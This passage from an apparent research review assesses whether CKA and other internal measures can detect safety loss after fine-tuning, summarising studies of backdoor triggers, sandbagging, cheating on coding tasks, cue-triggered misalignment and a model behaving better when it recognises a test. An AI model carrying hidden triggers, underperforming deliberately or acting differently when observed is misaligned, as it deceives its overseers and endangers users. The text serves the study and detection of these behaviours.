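Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain why this often fails after narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders minimise the total reconstruction error, and a rare, faint change contributes little to it. They therefore spend their limited number of active features on common patterns, much as CKA gives most of its weight to strong directions. Kassem and colleagues added a second error term for the difference **Δ** between the two models' activations:

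‖**Δ** − (W_after − W_before)**z**‖²

The columns of W_before and W_after are the features' directions in the two models. Only the 80% of features reserved for differences can contribute to this term, so common patterns cannot dominate it. The training data also included answers written by each model, to make the differences larger.

Kassem and colleagues then tested whether the features affected behaviour. Strengthening one feature increased misaligned answers in models trained on harmful advice, and even in the original model. Strengthening another made the models refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with harmful requests. The new method found features with such effects in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while earlier crosscoders found them in four to six.

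They describe the earlier methods' failures as false positives, but these are misses. Their test for actual false positives compared two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature is equally strong in both, every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out false positives between identical models, but harmless fine-tuning would be a harder test because it creates real differences. Even in the successful cases, usually only the top one of three candidate features affected the behaviour.

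The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that dictionary methods cannot distinguish this from a feature that training created. It recommends treating apparently new features as hypotheses to test. Kassem and colleagues ran the kind of test required when they strengthened and weakened features.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

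Averaging differences over ordinary text reveals changes that occur almost everywhere. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead look for changes that occur on only a few prompts. They fine-tune a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns what the suspect does on ordinary inputs, including harmless changes from training, but not what the suspect does on prompts that the training set lacks.

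They then run both models on new prompts and calculate a score for each prompt *x*:

score(*x*) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(reference activations, suspect activations)]

A high score means the reference has not learned to imitate the suspect on that prompt. If fine-tuning moved only the representations of harmful prompts along the refusal direction, those prompts should score high, even though the shift would have little effect on CKA over a large set of ordinary text.

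Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this score. The table gives the quality of the ranking, which is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. It also shows how many standard deviations above ordinary prompts the prompts that trigger the behaviour scored.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality | Quality of a random ranking | Score of trigger prompts |
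|---|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors made for the study | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 7 to 204 |
| Four backdoors made by others | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 15 to 205 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

Prompts related to a trigger often scored highly too. One model responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above normal. An investigator who had never thought of that trigger could have found a clue to it from these prompts. This is less likely for a trigger such as a random string of characters, which has no related prompts.

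The result for cheating on coding tasks is weaker than it looks, because only one group of prompts was relevant and the model's later training had focused almost entirely on that kind of prompt. The method also only ranks prompts, so some will come first even if the suspect model is harmless. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that two chat models with different training histories can differ on harmful requests without any tampering. The original model is the obvious reference for a fine-tuned one, which should reduce this problem. But if a behaviour also appears on the ordinary prompts used for matching, the reference will learn it and the difference will disappear.

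### Connecting two models

Model stitching tests whether one model's later layers can use another model's activations. It joins the early layers of a front model *f* to the later layers of an end model *g*, usually with a small trained layer T between them:

output(*x*) = g_late(T(f_early(*x*)))

T is normally an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The rest of both models stays fixed. If the combined model performs well, the front model's activations contain the information the end model needs, in a form that T can convert.

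*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) explains that the result depends on how researchers train T. Training T to produce correct answers can be too lenient, because T may reach the right output in an unusual way. Training it to reproduce the end model's activations can be too strict, because this penalises differences that don't affect the later layers' output.

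T can also undo the kind of damage that matters after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning stops refusals by shrinking the component along the refusal direction to a tenth of its size, a trained T can multiply that component by ten and restore every refusal. It can also reverse a reflection or a constant shift. In these cases, high performance after stitching would show only that the information survived.

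Researchers can leave T out when stitching a model to its descendant because the units already correspond. Connecting the fine-tuned early layers to the parent's later layers tests whether the early changes are enough to remove refusals, and connecting the parent's early layers to the fine-tuned later layers does the same for the later changes. Guo and colleagues did something similar when they copied activations from a safe model into a fine-tuned one. However, if the fine-tuned later layers have adapted to the new early activations, stitching without T can give a false alarm, because the combined model might not refuse even though the fine-tuned model still would.

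Successful stitching does not show that two models rely on the same information. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite work by Smith and others in which image classifiers that used different visual cues could still be stitched together. An image may contain both cues, so T can translate one into the other and the stitched model can still classify the image correctly.

Their remedy uses artificial images, made by adjusting random noise until the front model's activations nearly match those for a real photograph. The end model may respond quite differently to the artificial image and the photograph if it relies on other cues. They train T to reproduce the end model's behaviour on the artificial images, then test the combined model on real ones. Agreement falls if the two models ignore different things. The method exposed differences between classifiers that ordinary stitching had rated as similar,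 including differences between ordinary classifiers and those trained to resist small hostile changes to images. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for refusals in language models.

### What each measure can miss

Most of these measures need some information about the behaviour, either to calculate a score or to tell whether a change is relevant. The table lists what each measure requires in advance and what it can still miss.

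| Measure | What a researcher needs in advance | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-direction displacement, probes and the harmful-to-harmless CKA ratio | A relevant direction or labelled prompts | Behaviours that nobody thought to examine |
| Features from the original model's sparse autoencoder | A suitable autoencoder, and examples of the behaviour to pick out relevant features | Changes that its features cannot represent |
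| Shesha drift | Suitable comparison inputs and a calibrated threshold | Damage to a few faint directions |
| Average activation difference | No particular behaviour, but a control model to rule out false alarms | Changes with no trace on ordinary text, and traces weakened by varied training data |
| Shifts along several trait directions | The directions, and earlier training runs with measured behaviour | Traits outside the chosen set and unfamiliar training methods |
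| Jointly trained feature dictionary | No particular behaviour, but a behavioural test for each candidate feature | Rotated features that look new, and changes absent from its training text |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean reference model and a broad set of prompts | Behaviours that also occur on ordinary prompts, and triggers with no related prompts |
| Stitching with a trained layer | A task on which to measure performance | Any change that the trained layer can undo |
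| Stitching without a trained layer | Matching units and a test of the behaviour | Changes that alter behaviour only when early and later layers act together |

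## What a high score contributes to a safety judgement

The argument from a high CKA score to intact safe behaviour runs as follows:

1. CKA between the original and fine-tuned activations is close to 1.
2. Therefore, fine-tuning preserved the layer's representation of its inputs.
3. Therefore, it preserved the information behind safe behaviour.
4. Therefore, the model still uses that information.
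5. Therefore, safe behaviour survived.

Researchers sometimes infer compatible behaviour almost directly from a high similarity score. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), a paper on transferring knowledge between language models of different sizes, reports high CKA between the layers of Llama 2 chat models on programming problems. It infers that there is "no strong behavioral incompatibility" when layer outputs are used to transfer knowledge.

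### Where the argument can fail

A high CKA score does not establish that fine-tuning left a layer's representations unchanged, because CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance and ignores any shift that all inputs share. The score also covers only the inputs used in the comparison, so the layer may represent other inputs quite differently after fine-tuning.

If CKA is exactly 1, we can infer that the original and fine-tuned activations contain the same information. Their centred Gram matrices are proportional, so the fine-tuned activations are a rotated or reflected copy of the original ones, apart from their scale and a constant shift. Every linear readout of the original activations therefore has an exact counterpart in the copy. A score even slightly below 1 doesn't guarantee this. In Pont and Garth's experiments on online comments, erasing a concept removed most of the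 linear information about it but left CKA at about 0.99.

Most of the evidence from fine-tuned language models concerns whether models use the information they contain. Zhu and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless prompts in models that had become more harmful, and Guo and colleagues restored lost refusals with ten examples. The models had apparently kept the information but no longer acted on it.

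A causal experiment can test this step. Li and colleagues found that a model retained at least 90% of its performance on a task with only the components attached to its 400 most important connections. Corrupting those connections did much more damage than corrupting the same number chosen at random, and many layers contributed almost nothing. CKA can't distinguish activity that a model uses from activity that doesn't affect its output. None of the tasks concerned safety, so the 90% figure may not apply to refusals.

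Finally, a model can use the relevant information and still behave unsafely. Many of the harmful replies that Zhu and colleagues collected came after the model had explicitly mentioned safety or ethics in its thinking trace. A model may also refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when a prompt contains a particular cue.

These failures show that the argument is not a proof. It could still be useful evidence, because a training run that changes very little about a model probably won't change its refusals.

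### Which measure to monitor

Hossain and colleagues recommend monitoring CKA throughout fine-tuning because, they argue, it gives an early warning, whereas statistics on a model's answers reveal a collapse only once it is complete. Such monitoring could be useful in practice because, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their models less safe. CKA needs only one pass through the network per prompt, while a refusal test requires the model to write an answer and a judge to grade it, so a developer could calculate CKA more often.

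*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures on vision models and found that linear CKA and Procrustes distance were among the best at distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones. But training changes nearly everything about a network, so distinguishing the two is much easier than detecting a loss of refusals.

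Hossain and colleagues' results can't show that the warning comes early, because they report CKA and refusals only before and after fine-tuning. To test this, they would need to measure both at regular intervals during training, with alarm thresholds set so that both measures produce equally few false alarms.

Hossain and colleagues' choice of measures also shows how easily a geometric explanation can be fitted to a known result. When WildGuard lost most of its refusals, the distance between its average harmful and harmless activations rose slightly relative to the spread within each group. They point instead to the distance itself, which fell from 11.03 to 7.94. But that distance also fell in LlamaGuard, from 12.34 to 9.97, while the refusal rate rose. A developer who did not already know the refusal rates would have had no reason to treat only WildGuard's fall as a warning.

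Zhu and colleagues' ratio of CKA distances on harmful and harmless prompts is better suited to the purpose. The harmless prompts serve as a control, since a new answer format should affect both groups. In the 3B model, the ratio was high in the early layers, fell to between 0.85 and 0.95 in layers 12 to 16, and then rose to a later peak. Zhu and colleagues chose which of the two high regions to treat as meaningful after seeing these values, although their penalty experiment then gave causal support for that choice. A developer using the ratio on a new model would need a rule for choosing layers before seeing the results.

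A third position is that only behavioural and causal tests count as evidence. The developer wants to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and the most direct way to find out is to send it some. Any internal measure has to be validated against behaviour before anyone can interpret it, so errors in the behavioural tests carry over to the measure. Three hundred graded answers also cost little compared with most fine-tuning runs, which weakens the argument for avoiding behavioural tests because of their cost.

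### What behavioural tests can miss

The main difficulty for this third position is that a behavioural test covers only the prompts it contains. If a model fulfils none of 300 harmful requests, the 95% upper limit on its true compliance rate is about 1%. With 20 requests, the limit is about 14%. These limits assume that the requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a cue that switches off refusals, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 97% chance of not containing the cue.

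Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced models with this weakness. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples, the rate rose to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%.

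The cue can be a subject instead of a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, matched the original model's.

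Further training on harmless data reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding instruction, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

A single behavioural score can also conceal which behaviours changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained low-rank adapters for eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items. To compare behaviours that started at different rates, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible:

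shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

They then compared these shifts with the usual summary, the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical summary rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the test items for a single model were resampled. Models trained on insecure code had an average summary rate of 0.00, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. The summary was still a good guide to overall misalignment, with a correlation of 0.84. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the differences might not recur if training were repeated.

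The same problem appears within a single harm benchmark. In Hossain and colleagues' tests of WildGuard, overall attack success fell after training with their penalty, but attack success on requests involving physical harm rose from 0% to 10%. That rise was probably a single answer out of ten.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers recorded activations for pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted them to obtain a direction. When they suppressed that direction during automated audits, the model less often mentioned being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. Suppressing the other directions they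 tried, including random ones, had much smaller effects. In three separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

Models with equal behavioural scores can also have undergone different internal changes. In Xu and colleagues' unlearning experiments, the models' answers looked similarly poor, but CKA was high when retraining could restore performance and low when it could not.

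These are good reasons to distrust a single behavioural score, but they don't make CKA a suitable replacement. A CKA score computed on 300 prompts is also limited to those prompts. If none contains the cue, the activations that matter are missing from the comparison. If a researcher knows the cue and adds it to the prompts, the problem will be visible in the model's answers. Better behavioural tests worked in both studies. Dubiński and colleagues found the misalignment by changing the prompts, and Domingues and colleagues found the differences between models by measuring more behaviours.

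Other internal measures can fail in the same circumstances. Adding ordinary data to narrow training kept the standard questions from revealing GPT-4o's misalignment. It also weakened the traces that Minder and colleagues looked for in activation differences.

Internal measures are most useful when they suggest what to test, as Haselhorst and colleagues' method did with the Harry Potter trigger. The third position is therefore easiest to defend as the view that safety judgements should rest on behavioural and causal tests, and that internal measures help to choose those tests. CKA helps less with this choice than methods that point to particular prompts or topics, because a single number per layer does not show what changed.

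### How much a high score should change the estimate

Whether CKA is useful depends on how often models that lost their refusals get high scores, compared with models that kept them. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20% of fine-tuning runs remove a model's refusals. A CKA above 0.95 occurs in 90% of the models that keep their refusals and in 60% of those that lose them. For 1,000 models, this gives:

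| | Refusals kept | Refusals lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA above 0.95 | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| CKA of 0.95 or below | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 models with high scores, 120 (about 14%) have lost their refusals. A high score therefore reduces the probability of a loss only from 20% to 14%. A low score is more informative, because it raises the probability to 50%. With these numbers, a low CKA score would be a reasonable warning, but a high score would be weak evidence that a model has kept its refusals. Supporters of monitoring can therefore argue that a low score justifies further testing without having to show that a high score justifies skipping it.

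Before scoring, a model has a 20% probability of having lost its refusals. If 90% of unaffected models score high, a high score reduces that probability to 1% only if no more than 3.6% of the models that lost their refusals also score high.

CKA could also add information after a behavioural test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a refusal test catches 95% of the losses and wrongly fails 2% of the models that kept their refusals. Then 794 models pass, of which ten have lost their refusals, so the probability of a loss is 1.3%. If CKA's errors are independent of the test's errors, a high score lowers this to 0.8%. But the losses the test misses may be those that affect only rare prompts, which CKA is likely to miss too. If all ten models have high scores, the probability of a loss after a high score is 1.4%, slightly higher than after the test alone.

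The few studies that measured both CKA and refusals covered too few models to provide real values for this calculation. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) shows how researchers could report such values. Its audit detected 56.2% of malicious fine-tunes and wrongly flagged 1% of benign ones. If 20% of fine-tunes were malicious, which is also an invented figure, a flag would raise the probability that a model was malicious to 93%, and a clean result would lower it to 10%. Subtle, unintended damage from harmless training remained difficult to detect, and this is where a developer is most likely to rely on CKA.

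### A calibration that would earn the score a role

To find the real error rates, researchers would need many fine-tuned models known to have either lost or kept their refusals. They should define this loss in advance, for example as a drop of ten percentage points in the refusal rate on several hundred harmful prompts. Both groups should include low-rank and full fine-tuning on a variety of data. The group that kept its refusals should include models that learned a great deal from fine-tuning, because otherwise CKA could separate the groups just by how much training they had received.

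Domingues and colleagues' 104 adapters would be a useful starting point. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. Comparing each misaligned model with its control would help separate a loss of safety from ordinary adaptation to a subject or format. The collection is better suited to studying misalignment than refusals, because no model's refusal rate, averaged over the datasets, changed by more than about six percentage points. Calibrating for refusals would require additional models and several random seeds for each training setup.

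The comparison should use harmful and harmless prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the refusal test. Researchers should calculate debiased CKA on each group separately and on an equal mixture of both, since the separate scores miss a shift of one whole group relative to the other. Some prompts should contain cues from the fine-tuning data, as in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. Researchers should also compare each score with a shuffled baseline.

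Measuring similarity at several layers and token positions would cover more of the computation. The end of any thinking trace and the first few tokens of the answer are sensible additions to the last token of the prompt. The two models may write different traces, so both should process the same text. Otherwise, the comparison would mix differences in wording with differences in representation.

Comparing 36 layers at three token positions on three sets of prompts gives 324 CKA scores, and some of them will separate the two groups by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the layers, positions and threshold using one collection of models, then test that fixed rule on a second collection. The second should contain different model families and training datasets, because several checkpoints from one run are not independent evidence.

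The second collection would also have to include about 80 models that lost their refusals, none of them with a high score, to show with 95% confidence that no more than 3.6% of such models score high. Researchers should compare CKA with simpler predictors too, such as the number of training steps, the change in output probabilities and a 20-prompt refusal test. If one of these predicts the outcome equally well, CKA adds little.

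Even a successful calibration would apply only to similar models and training methods, and only if nobody had manipulated the score. Within those limits, a developer could use CKA to decide which checkpoints to test first or most thoroughly.

### What developers and evaluators use

A web search for system cards (developers' reports on a model's capabilities and safety) found none that used CKA or another representational similarity score. The search did not cover guidance from the European Union or from NIST, the US standards agency, so it is only weak evidence that institutions do not use such scores. The documents that describe their methods rely mainly on behavioural tests.

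Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks for customers who fine-tune GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini on its Azure service. Microsoft screens the training data, then simulates conversations with the finished model. If the rate of harmful answers about violence, sex, hate or self-harm exceeds a threshold, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft sets the thresholds beforehand, as in a good calibration, and customers can't change them. But simulated conversations could miss a model that misbehaves only in response to cues from its training data. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, states that the company tests all fine-tuned models, but the guide doesn't describe the method.

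The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated scenarios. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, where it could have opportunities to sabotage the development of future systems.

Anthropic has argued for examining what changed between two models, much as programmers review only the changed lines of a large program. In the Opus 4.6 assessment, its researchers compared several checkpoints from the later stages of training by inspecting the sparse autoencoder features whose activity had risen or fallen most, instead of using a similarity index. Features related to uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, and features related to science-fiction AIs had become less active on tests of agentic misbehaviour. The researchers found no particularly concerning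 pattern. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a large increase in features related to being tested. A CKA score could have fallen for the same reason, but the researchers could not have learned from it what to investigate.
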